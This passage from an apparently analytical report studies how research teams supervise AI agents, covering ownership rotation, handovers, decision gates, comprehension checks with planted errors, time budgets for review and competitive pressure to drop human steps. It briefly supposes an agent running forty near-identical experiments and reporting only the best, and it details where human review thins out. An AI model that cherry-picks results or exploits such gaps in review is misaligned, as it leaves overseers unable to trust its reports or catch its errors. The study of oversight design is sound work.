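An ownership rotation replaces the thread owner herself, usually after some months. It is useful mainly because it might catch assumptions nobody has questioned since the first week. Suppose the team in the filter example picked its benchmark on the second day because a colleague had already set it up. Every comparison since then has used that benchmark, and the owner has approved them all. A new owner, who has no earlier approvals to defend, can ask why there is only one benchmark.

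The old owner may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a similar filter failed in March or which of the agent's habits to distrust. Rotation can lose that knowledge and make it unclear who is responsible. If filter B turns out to be worthless two weeks after a handover, the old owner can say she only proposed it, and the new owner can say she inherited it.

### A handover, step by step

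A careful handover of a research thread might take about three weeks:

1. The agent drafts a written state of the thread from its logs, covering the question, the main results, past decisions, running jobs and decisions that are due. The outgoing owner corrects the draft.
2. The outgoing owner writes down her open doubts herself, because a log cannot contain a suspicion she never typed.
3. The two owners work on live decisions together. At first the newcomer records what she would do before she sees what the outgoing owner decides. Later they swap roles, but the outgoing owner stays responsible until a fixed date.
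4. The newcomer re-derives one key decision, working from the raw results to her own conclusion before she reads the rationale. An early decision that much of the later work depends on is usually the best choice.
5. She explains the thread back to the outgoing owner, who corrects her. The team then changes the name in the record and gives her permission to pause, redirect and stop the agents.

In the filter thread, the newcomer might choose the benchmark again from scratch. She would write down what the new training data should improve, look for tests that measure it, and check each test for overlap with the training pages. She would then find the leaked questions even if the written state didn't mention them.

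Permissions are easy to forget when a research thread changes owner. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects. The main barriers they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

### Handovers in hospitals

The best-known evidence for structured handovers comes from I-PASS, a format that doctors in training use to hand over patients to one another. Its five elements adapt fairly easily to the filter thread.

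| I-PASS element | Invented entry for the filter thread |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | High stakes, because the next large training run depends on this decision. |
| Patient summary | Filter B scored 63.5, against 61.0 for the current filter. |
| Action list | Retest B by Thursday without the pages that contain benchmark questions. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If B gains less than 0.5 points on unseen questions, keep the current filter. |
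| Synthesis by receiver | The new owner explains in her own words why the gain may not be real. |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared the six months before nine pediatric training programs introduced I-PASS with six months afterward. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods. Harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, which suggests that the patients had not simply become healthier. But the study had no control group, and the program also included workshops, role-playing and observation by senior doctors, so the handover format may explain only part of the improvement.

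Better handover documents do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) checked 705 handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.

I-PASS handovers take place between shifts, so they resemble attention shifts more than changes of ownership. Doctors also have only minutes to pass on information about patients who may get worse overnight. A new thread owner can check the records for anything the handover omitted, so she probably gains less from the format, though she still has to know what to look for.

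Hospitals also rotate doctors over longer periods, which is more like changing a thread's owner. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* covered more than 95,000 patients over nine years. Patients present when trainees changed over stayed 0.13 to 0.20 days longer, but were no more likely to die or need critical care in the following week. In French intensive care units, where trainees change every six months, *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* found no overall effect on mortality in the first month but higher mortality among the less severely ill, which may be because newcomers concentrated on the sickest patients. A new thread owner could similarly study the major decisions and miss a problem in a routine one.

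The evidence for the joint period is weaker. Since 2012, new doctors in the UK have had to shadow the person they are replacing for at least four days. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* (Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin, 2021) analyzed 644,018 emergency admissions and found no significant effect on deaths within a week (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.13). Changeover day had not significantly raised mortality before the program either, so shadowing had little to improve on this measure. The study could also have missed a small benefit.

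### Mandatory rotation of auditors

The most relevant evidence on fresh scrutiny comes from auditing, where a new partner inherits files and judgments that someone else approved. American companies can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the partner in charge must change every five years, according to CFO Dive. The European Union instead requires companies to let other audit firms bid after ten years.

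Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential regulatory data on 3,852 partner changes at large American audit firms, 62% of them mandatory. On most measures, audit quality neither declined as partners stayed longer nor improved when a new one took over. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to their published accounts in the first two years after a change, which could mean that new partners were finding old errors.

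A smaller study of 171 partner changes that the five-year rule had forced, however, found no material improvement in audit quality and some evidence of more misstatements in the first year or years afterward. The researchers urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements were rare, CPA Practice Advisor reports.

Evidence from auditing also suggests that familiarity lets errors last longer. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang found that misstatements lasted about 18% longer after ten years with the same audit firm than after one year. Beyond ten years, longer tenure made no significant difference. Research teams similarly care about how long a wrong assumption goes unnoticed. But the finding is about the tenure of the whole firm, so it does not show that replacing one person would help.

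Rotation may have a larger effect when more of the team changes. Gipper and colleagues found more corrected accounts and more auditors' opinions reporting weak financial controls when the lead partner changed together with a review partner or senior manager. Firms may be more likely to replace a whole team at a troubled client, which could explain part of this result. But Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, also favors changing the whole firm and suggests that gradual rotation may limit what one new partner can influence.

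A new thread owner who keeps the same agent, with its notes and memory, is in much the same position as a new audit partner who keeps the old team. She may inherit the agent's view of every problem. She could use a separate agent for the decision she re-derives, with the same precautions as in an independent reproduction, while the original agent continues the thread.

The comparison with auditing has limits. Audit files persist, as an agent's logs do, but auditors rotate mainly because they may grow too close to a client who pays them. A thread owner is more likely to be loyal to her own earlier decisions. The five-year limit for auditors is also far longer than most research threads last. Gipper and colleagues suggest that this limit may be short enough to prevent audit quality from declining, so their result provides little evidence about what happens when nobody rotates.

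### Clear ownership and software defects

Evidence from software supports leaving owners in place. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied the compiled files in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each file, they counted the minor contributors, who each made less than 5% of its changes, and measured the top contributor's share of the changes. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of failures, as reported in a review by Wilson (2011). A value near 1 means failures rose closely with the measure, and a negative value means failures fell as the measure rose.

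| | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the file | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The last column is weak partly because users had reported few Windows 7 failures at that point. Files with more minor contributors still had more failures after the researchers controlled for size and other known causes.

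*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) found a similar pattern in four Microsoft products, where source files without a strong owner had about six times as many bugs on average. This may be only because difficult code attracts both bugs and extra contributors. However, an earlier replication on open-source software, which Greiler and colleagues cite, found strong correlations in only half the projects. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) also found that at one company, more minor contributors did not necessarily mean worse code.

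Rotation need not produce the arrangement that Bird and colleagues warn about, since a thread can have several owners in succession but only one at a time. The risk is greatest during the handover. Engineers told Greiler and colleagues that a transfer of ownership was one reason a file might have no strong owner. Very short terms are risky too, because a year-long thread with 12-week terms would have four or five owners, none of whom had seen most of it.

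### When the only expert leaves

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 1,932 popular open-source projects by finding the smallest group of developers that included a main author for at least half the files. The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects. In 315 projects, all of these core developers had left, and 41% of those projects attracted a replacement.

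*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo et al., 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. Because the code and its history usually remain public, these figures suggest that complete records are not enough to produce someone who can take over. But many projects may have ended simply because nobody wanted to continue them, which is less of a problem for a laboratory that can assign a successor.

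The estimates are also rough. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), developers from only 39% of the surveyed projects agreed that losing the named people would cause serious trouble. Many of the others said someone else could take over.

*Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) argues for regularly moving people between projects. Each move slows work slightly but makes it less likely that one departure will end a project. The argument applies well to research threads that must outlast their owners, but it is weaker for a three-month thread that the team could abandon without much harm.

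AI makes the truck factor harder to interpret. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that authorship used to be reasonable evidence of understanding because people generally had to write the code themselves. Now someone who merges an agent's code may understand all of it or none. A list of past thread owners has the same problem, because five names on the list do not mean that five people could run the thread. Wheeler proposes checking instead whether people can predict how a system will behave, find where to make a change and reconstruct the reasons behind its design. He has not tested this on a whole team, but a research team could check its former thread owners in the same way.

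### How long the thread lacks an informed owner

If a new owner needs *r* weeks to become informed and serves for *T* weeks, the thread lacks an informed owner for *r*/*T* of the time unless owners overlap. During an overlap, the new owner learns about the thread before her term begins, while the outgoing owner keeps making the decisions.

Suppose *r* is 3 and the thread's owner normally spends 20 hours a week on it. During the overlap, the newcomer spends 20 hours a week learning and the outgoing owner spends 5 extra hours a week explaining. Each handover then takes 75 hours of their combined time. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

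| | *T* = 12 weeks | *T* = 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time without an informed owner if there is no overlap | 25% | 5.8% |
| The same, in weeks per year | 13 | 3 |
| Handovers per year | 4.3 | 1 |
| Cost of overlapping, in hours per year | 325 | 75 |
| Cost as a share of the owner's usual time on the thread | 31% | 7% |

The 12-week terms look hard to justify. Rotating that often would have to expose enough additional errors to make up for either leaving a thread without an informed owner for a quarter of the year or spending almost a third more human time.

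The time needed to catch up also depends on how fast the agents work. Suppose the thread has *W* weeks of history and the newcomer can absorb *k* weeks' worth in each week of study, while the agents add another week's worth. She catches up when *kr* = *W* + *r*, so

*r* = *W*/(*k* − 1).

With 24 weeks of history and *k* = 9, she needs three weeks. If the agents had been producing twice as much all along, *k* would be 4.5 and she would need almost seven weeks, more than half of a 12-week term. Pausing the agents while she learns would cut her catch-up time to just over five weeks, but the thread would make no progress during the pause.

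A 52-week term has a different drawback. Many threads end sooner, so they would never change hands. A six-month thread could have a single handover that finishes a few weeks before an expensive decision, such as a large training run, so that the new owner's doubts could still change the plan. If the two owners didn't overlap, the thread would lack an informed owner for about 12% of the six months.

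Audit firms seem to arrange overlap between partners where the stakes are highest. Gipper and colleagues found signs that the next partner at a large client shadows the current one before taking over. Lead partners' hours jumped in their first year at smaller clients but not at large ones.

### Learning the thread only from the AI

A new owner can catch up most easily by asking the agent to explain the thread. But if the agent has always treated the benchmark as settled, it will probably do so in its explanation too. Rotation would then replace someone who remembers the early doubts about the benchmark with someone who knows the thread only through the system she is supposed to supervise.

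Software teams have begun to depend on agents in this way. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who could not understand agent-written code, so they had agents diagnose its bugs and relied on automated tests to check the repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that when agents' merged code needed fixing, the same agent did the work 69.6% of the time. In human teams, experienced insiders often take over code that its owner has abandoned, but when an agent both writes and repairs the code, there is no such insider to take it over.

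Even full records leave out what people never wrote down. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) says that the knowledge in an AI coding session is "simply gone" when the session ends. A team that logs the agent's whole context can avoid most of that loss, but the log will still lack the owner's unwritten doubts and any decisions she and a colleague made in conversation.

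The open doubts and the re-derived decision are therefore the most important parts of the handover. The newcomer should read the doubts before the agent's summary, and the team can give her a comprehension check before she takes over. Replacing the agent's model in the same week is also risky, since both the owner and the model would be new to the thread. But the evidence for spacing out such changes is weak. In the study of more than 95,000 hospital patients, separating the trainees' changeover from the senior doctors' did not significantly reduce the delays.

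### Paired owners and outside reviewers

A team can spread knowledge of a thread without regularly replacing its owner by having a second owner follow it for five hours a week, or 260 hours a year. This takes much more time than an annual handover with overlap (75 hours) but less than handovers every 12 weeks (325 hours a year). A second owner also protects against a sudden departure, when there may be no time for overlap.

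Pairs can end up with nobody in charge because each person assumes the other has checked. Greiler and colleagues distinguish collective ownership, where a group shares clear responsibilities, from non-ownership, where several people make changes and nobody is accountable. Microsoft's Office team discouraged strong individual ownership but made sure an expert in each area knew about changes and approved them. In a research pair, one person should be accountable for each decision, even if both know the thread.

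An outside review takes less work than rotating ownership. The reviewer might read the raw results once a month and re-derive one decision, while the owner, who knows the thread well, stays in charge of it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, so the reviewer's own project should not depend on the result.

The outside reviewer will also get used to the thread, and after a year she may no longer notice that it has only one benchmark. American audit rules address this problem by requiring both the lead partner and the review partner to rotate after five years. A research team could replace its outside reviewer every few months with little disruption, since she doesn't have to keep the thread running.

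## What the designs cost together and how they interact

No single design protects information, skill, time and authority, so a team has good reason to combine designs, but all six take time from the same researchers.

| Design | Mainly preserves | Blocks the pipeline? | Does its cost grow with AI output? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales and decision summaries | Information | No | Yes, if people read them all | Direct on accuracy, borrowed on whether readers judge better |
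| Decision gates | Time and authority | Yes | Yes, unless the team limits their number | Direct, from academic research pipelines |
| Comprehension checks | Information | Yes, if approval depends on passing | Yes, if each approval can bring a check | Borrowed from psychology, airport security and programming |
| Unaided practice | Skill | No | No, it depends on the number of researchers | Borrowed from medicine, aviation and programming |
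| Human reproduction | Information, and some skill | Only before high-stakes decisions | Not for a fixed number of experiments | Direct on how results fail to transfer, borrowed on how well people reproduce them |
| Rotating ownership | Information and authority | No, if the owners overlap | Partly, because newcomers have more to learn | Borrowed from hospitals, auditing and software |

Gates have the most direct evidence, but they take more of people's time as the agents produce more. Practice takes the same amount of time however much the agents produce, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI researchers. None of the six designs gives anyone more time. A gate makes the agents wait for the thread owner, who still has to find the time to decide well.

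### A weekly budget for five researchers

Suppose five researchers work a combined 200 hours a week, and their agents run 300 experiments. The figures are invented, though several are based on the schemes described earlier.

| Design | What the team does at 300 experiments | Hours at 300 | Hours at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reads all of them, at 5 minutes each | 25 | 75 |
| Gates | Decides at 36 gates, at 20 minutes each | 12 | 36 |
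| Reproduction | Does three 16-hour rewrites a fortnight | 24 | 24 |
| Practice | Spends 6 hours a fortnight per researcher | 15 | 15 |
| Comprehension checks | Runs 12, at half an hour of staff time each | 6 | 18 |
| Handovers | Makes five or six a year, at 75 hours each | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 90 (45%) | 176 (88%) |

At 300 experiments, the team has 110 hours left for choosing questions, directing agents, meetings and writing. At 900, it has 24 hours left, less than five per researcher.

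Reproduction, practice and handovers take a fixed 47 hours, while the other three designs start at 43 hours and grow in proportion to the number of experiments. With *v* times the original number of experiments, the total is 47 + 43*v* hours. It reaches 200 hours when *v* is about 3.6, or roughly 1,070 experiments a week. Each extra experiment takes 8.6 minutes of human time, and a team could ask whether an experiment is worth that time before an agent runs it.

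Even 88% may be too low, because handovers would probably take more than 8 hours a week. The newcomer in the earlier example caught up on 24 weeks of history in three weeks. If the agents had produced three times as much all along, she could absorb only three weeks of history per week of study, not nine, and would need 24/(3 − 1) = 12 weeks to catch up. Since that is four times as long, handovers would take 32 hours a week, and the six designs would use all 200 hours.

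Reproduction stays at 24 hours only because the team rewrites a smaller share of the experiments, one in 600 at the higher volume compared with one in 200 at the lower. The team can still estimate the error rate about as well as before, because the estimate's accuracy depends on the number of experiments people rewrite and hardly at all on the share. But if 5% of experiments are wrong, the agents produce 45 wrong ones a week instead of 15, and people rewrite no more of them than before.

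### What sampling and grouping leave unseen

At 900 experiments, the team can reduce the load by reading a sample or by reviewing related work together.

| Change | Hours saved | What the team may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random third of the summaries | 50 | Anything in the other 600 |
| Or read one 10-minute summary for every six related experiments | 50 | Oddities that the group summary omits |
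| Keep only 36 gates, for the most expensive decisions | 24 | 72 decisions, until agents have acted on them |
| Or review all 108 decisions in 36 half-hour batches | 18 | A weak decision in a batch that looks sound overall |
| Keep only 12 comprehension checks | 12 | Whether people understood another 24 approvals |

Either change to the summaries, together with 36 gates and 12 checks, brings the total back to 90 hours.

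The choice between sampling individual summaries and reading group summaries depends on how much the group summaries leave out. If readers recognize flaws equally well in either format, they catch more with group summaries when the share of visible flaws included in them is larger than the share of individual summaries the team would read. For example, if the team would read one third of the individual summaries, the group summaries can omit more than half of the visible flaws and the team would still catch more by reading them.

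Grouping can also expose problems that no individual summary shows. If an agent runs forty nearly identical experiments and reports the best, the summary of that run may look fine, but a list of all forty shows that the agent picked the best one. Random sampling lets the team estimate how many flaws it is missing. The team could use both methods by reading every group summary and opening ten individual summaries at random, which adds less than an hour.

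For gates, Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This helps a reviewer judge related actions, but she needs to be able to refuse one change without rejecting the whole batch. They also recommend automatic checks for properties that need no judgment, and a written limit on what agents may do without approval. This limit would determine in advance which 72 decisions go through without a gate.

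Work deserves more attention when other work depends on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and revised fourteen others. Reviewers who chose what to check purely at random would be no more likely to check such an argument than a result that nothing else uses.

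An agent's success rate on a task doesn't measure how much damage its failures do, so it isn't enough to decide how lightly to sample that task. Going only by the success rates that EconoTimes reported, reviewers would lightly sample agents' work watching training runs but not their work writing serving code. Yet a missed problem in a large training run might do far more damage than serving code that visibly breaks.

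### How soon the volume could triple

OpenAI's usage figures suggest that a team might not have long to prepare. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of researchers' agent use, at list prices, has recently doubled about once a month. If that continued, usage would triple in about seven weeks. The company's own figures fit this growth, with the median researcher using more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

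The number of experiments probably grows more slowly than spending. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August and 5.7 per researcher in October, an increase of about 84% if the two measures are comparable. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown and could itself limit progress. More spending can also pay for longer tasks or more expensive models, which don't necessarily produce more summaries to read.

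The load is also uneven across researchers. In August, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of agent work a day. If one member of the five-person team used that much and the other four used $600 each, she would account for about three quarters of the team's agent use. A budget of 18 hours per researcher would then be far too small for her, and her colleagues would have hours left over unless they did much of her reviewing.

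Researchers cannot read everything that models produce at this scale. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) reports 198,200 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per researcher per day for research and infrastructure code, and 158,800 for technical help and review. These two categories grew the most between late January and early August. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one researcher would need about 18 hours to read a single day's tokens from both.

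Time saved by AI could offset some of the time spent on supervision. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. That would cover about two fifths of the 18 hours each researcher spends on the six designs. But the scientists mostly put the time into more research, and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. Most of them probably use AI less heavily than the team in this example, so they may save less time but also have less to supervise.

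A laboratory could instead reduce its staff. In a survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI describes, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. At that rate, the team of five would lose two people and 80 hours. Practice and handovers would take less time with a smaller team, but the other designs would not, so the total at 300 experiments would fall only from 90 hours to about 81. The designs would then take up 67% of the remaining 120 hours, up from 45%. The trade might still be worth making, but a laboratory considering it should count the lost supervision as well as the lost research.

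### How many agents one person can supervise

Published figures show how many agents people run, but not how many they can supervise well. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Such use is less common outside the company. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that just over 10% of users of the coding agent Codex managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that employees at the 99th percentile generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, equivalent to seven and a half agents working through an eight-hour day.

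Nobody seems to have measured how the quality of supervision changes as a researcher adds agents. A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If an agent works for *w* minutes between decisions and each decision takes *s* minutes to judge properly, a person who does nothing else can keep up with

*N* = (*w* + *s*)/*s*

agents. With *w* = 60 and *s* = 10, she can supervise seven. If she can spend only 45% of her time on decisions, she can supervise about three, fewer than most OpenAI researchers run at their daily peak. The 60 and the 10 are invented, and those peaks include agents that other agents started, which may never need a person's decision.

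Agents that work longer without interruption do not necessarily raise the limit. If *w* doubles to 120 minutes and *s* stays at 10, she can supervise thirteen agents. But two hours of work may take twice as long to judge as one, in which case *s* rises to 20 minutes and *N* stays at seven. So the limit depends partly on whether summaries and automatic checks can keep *s* from growing.

### Where the designs help each other

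There is little evidence on how the designs work in combination. Zhu and colleagues tested gates together with deterministic code, but not with any of the other five designs. Mitchell and colleagues argue for using several mechanisms because each can interrupt a different part of the feedback loop in which tired reviewers reward output that is easy to skim. Friction keeps reviewers engaged, monitoring flags weak approvals, and changing incentives removes the pressure to approve. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. Most of the interactions below are also inferred from how the designs work.

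Rewriting an experiment to reproduce it is also practice, because the researcher has to build it, debug it and interpret the result. In the weekly budget, three of the five researchers do a rewrite each fortnight. If they did it without AI and skipped that fortnight's practice session, the team would save nine hours a week, minus the extra time that rewrites take without AI. But the agent has already chosen the question and designed the experiment, which are among the most important skills to practise, so a researcher who only did rewrites could lose the ability to do either.

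Comprehension checks can reveal gates where people approve work without judging it. Suppose reviewers at two gates each approve 97% of the work they see, but they catch eight of ten planted errors at the first gate and only one of ten at the second. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, even with only ten errors per gate. The high approval rate at the first gate probably means that the agents' work is good. The second gate does little except delay the agents, so the team should either give its reviewers better evidence and more time or remove the gate and use the reviewers' hours elsewhere.

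Rotation depends on good summaries, since a newcomer cannot reconstruct six months of decisions from raw logs. It also tests the summaries, because a successor can't fill the gaps in a vague entry from memory, as an owner who took part in the decision might do without noticing. The team can then use a list of the entries the newcomer didn't understand to find what its summary template is missing.

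### Where they get in each other's way

Too many gates can leave reviewers too little time at each one to catch flaws. Suppose the team has 12 hours a week for gates, and at each one the reviewer needs 8 minutes to open the files and recall the context before she can notice a flaw. After that, if she spends *t* minutes in total at the gate, her chance of catching a flaw is 1 − e^(−(*t* − 8)/12). If one decision in ten is flawed, the results are as follows.

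| Gates a week | Minutes at each | Chance of catching a flaw | Flaws caught a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40 | 93% | 1.7 |
| 36 | 20 | 63% | 2.3 |
| 72 | 10 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 108 | 6.7 | 0% | 0 |

Going from 18 gates to 36 catches more flaws, because the extra coverage outweighs the hastier reviews. Going to 72 halves the number caught, and with 108 gates the reviewer never gets past the 8 minutes needed to get into each decision. The curve behind these figures is invented, and a real reviewer would sometimes spot a glaring flaw at once. But wherever each decision takes some time to get into, adding gates should eventually reduce the number of flaws caught. The rule for dividing effort between gates and general oversight leaves this out because it treats each gate separately.

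Rotation can also leave few people independent enough to reproduce a thread's results. By the time a thread in a five-person team has its fourth owner, only one member has never owned it, and she may have lost some independence by covering a few of its gates while an owner was on holiday. A small team that rotates often will have to borrow reproducers from another team.

Summaries create a similar problem, because the more widely a team circulates them, the fewer people can attempt a practice task or a rewrite without knowing the agent's answer. Hiding the summary until the attempt is over helps only if the team selects the task before its members discuss the result.

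Practice can slow decisions at the gates, because while a researcher practices, her agents either wait for her or send their decisions to a colleague who knows the thread less well. Scheduling practice during the agents' long runs would avoid most of this.

### What to keep first when time is short

Some useful measures take almost no time, so a team under pressure has little reason to drop them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as targets for the volume of output. A manager can also stop counting refusals as delays. The other measures take more time, so a team has to choose among them.

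If a deadline halves supervision time to 45 hours while the agents still run 300 experiments, one team might prioritize the most consequential decisions and another skill.

| Design | Full budget | Consequences first | Skill first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Gates | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Reproduction | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Practice | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Comprehension checks | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Handovers | 8 | 0 | 8 |
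| Total | 90 | 45 | 45 |

The argument for putting consequences first is that some mistakes are hard to undo. Once a laboratory has used its computing on a large training run with a worthless filter, practice will not recover that computing. This order keeps all 36 gates, the checks on whether people understand what they approve at them, and a weekly rewrite of a high-stakes experiment. It also favors the design with the most direct evidence. Skills fade over months, so a few weeks without practice should do little harm.

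A temporary shortage can become permanent. The gates would keep operating while the reviewers got worse, and planted errors would probably be the only comprehension check to reveal the decline.

Putting skill first makes sense if the designs that are hardest to restore deserve the most protection. A team can turn gates and summaries back on in a day, but a researcher who has stopped designing experiments may need months to recover the skill, and a junior who never learned it would have to learn it from the beginning. Gates are also of little use without skilled reviewers. This order keeps 12 gates for the most expensive decisions, and people routinely read summaries only as part of the evidence at those gates. However, more bad decisions would get through in the meantime, and the evidence that experts lose skills by working with AI is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show.

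Mitchell and colleagues suggest a reason the order might differ. Breaks, rotation, planted errors, audits of past decisions, and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from approval do not depend on a reviewer's judgment at the moment of approval. A team whose main problem is exhaustion might therefore choose to keep these measures over extra gates and practice, though someone alert still has to act on what the audits and planted errors reveal.

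For a shortage of a few weeks, putting consequences first seems right. If the shortage has no end date, the case for putting skill first is stronger, because the team will depend on its reviewers' abilities for as long as it keeps any gates.

A team can also run fewer experiments. Going from 900 a week to 600 would reduce the time needed for the full set of designs from 176 hours to 133 without lowering the sampling rate, although a laboratory that did this alone might fall behind its competitors.

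## Whether these workflows survive competition between AI developers

A laboratory that makes its agents wait for people risks falling behind one that doesn't. The risk grows as AI speeds up research, even if people make each decision as quickly as before.

### Why the pressure grows

Suppose blocking steps used to take 10% of a research cycle, and AI makes the other 90% *k* times faster. The whole cycle then runs

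1/(0.1 + 0.9/*k*)

times as fast as it used to. A rival that also hands the human steps to AI speeds up the whole cycle *k* times. By keeping its human steps, the first laboratory gives up a share (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 9) of the speed it could have had.

| *k* | Speed-up with human steps | Speed-up without them | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 91% |

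However large *k* becomes, the laboratory with human steps cannot exceed ten times its original speed. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human code review becoming "a new bottleneck" as Claude produces more code.

Nobody seems to have published a value of *k* for AI research as a whole. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. If that meant the research cycle ran four times as fast, with human steps still taking a tenth of the original time, *k* would be 6, and removing those steps would raise the speed-up from four to six. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and higher output doesn't necessarily mean faster discoveries. Even so, developers may already be considerably tempted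 to remove the human steps.

### When waiting costs less

The calculation assumes that nothing else happens while people decide. If half the human steps can run alongside the experiments, the loss at *k* = 10 falls from 47% to 29%. At *k* = 100 it is still 90%, because the agents finish long before the people do. A team can reduce this loss by giving the agents other research threads while they wait. The limit is then the number of decisions people can make in a week, as in the five-researcher budget.

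Unaided practice, most human reproductions and handovers with overlap take working hours but don't block the pipeline. A laboratory can cover those hours by hiring, although hiring does much less to shorten a single difficult decision.

Computing power may be the real limit, as OpenAI has suggested. If 30% of the original cycle went on training runs that AI cannot speed up, the loss would never exceed 25%, because the rival has to wait for training runs too.

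A gate also need not leave expensive chips idle. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning fell by 59%, while the amount used by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Being able to shift computing power this way makes it easier to pause a single research thread, but it also means that holding back one model may do little to slow the laboratory as a whole.

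Human steps can also save time by preventing useless work. To break even, they must multiply the share of cycles that produce something usable by 0.1*k* + 0.9, which is 1.1 at *k* = 2, 1.9 at *k* = 10 and 10.9 at *k* = 100. HLER's gates and deterministic code together at best roughly doubled the number of sound studies, which would be enough at *k* = 10 but far from enough at *k* = 100.

Cycles differ in length, which that comparison ignores. Suppose a retest of filter B delays a 60-day training run by one day (the 60 is invented). The retest saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 60 chance of preventing a wasted run, however fast the agents write code. Competition should therefore threaten gates on quick, cheap experiments first. Even a laboratory that cared only about speed would have a reason to keep some gates before its largest runs.

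### The race argument

Some safeguards protect everyone but slow down the developer that adopts them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to such safeguards in a race. *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

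Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, so all the teams choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The temptation disappears when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. With three teams, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, the teams choose *s* = 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 70%. If the three teams halve their enmity, they all choose full safety.

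More surprisingly, the risk rises as teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same μ and *e*, it is 25% when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 50% when each knows only its own, and 52% when both know both. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

This model fits a blocking step that protects outsiders but does nothing for the project, not one that stops a worthless training run, because that step makes the team faster as well as safer. The model also has the teams choose only once, with no chance to respond to each other.

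### When restraint pays

Later models let developers respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with the threshold is. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

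The two firms do at least as well by pacing together from the threshold as by racing from it when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

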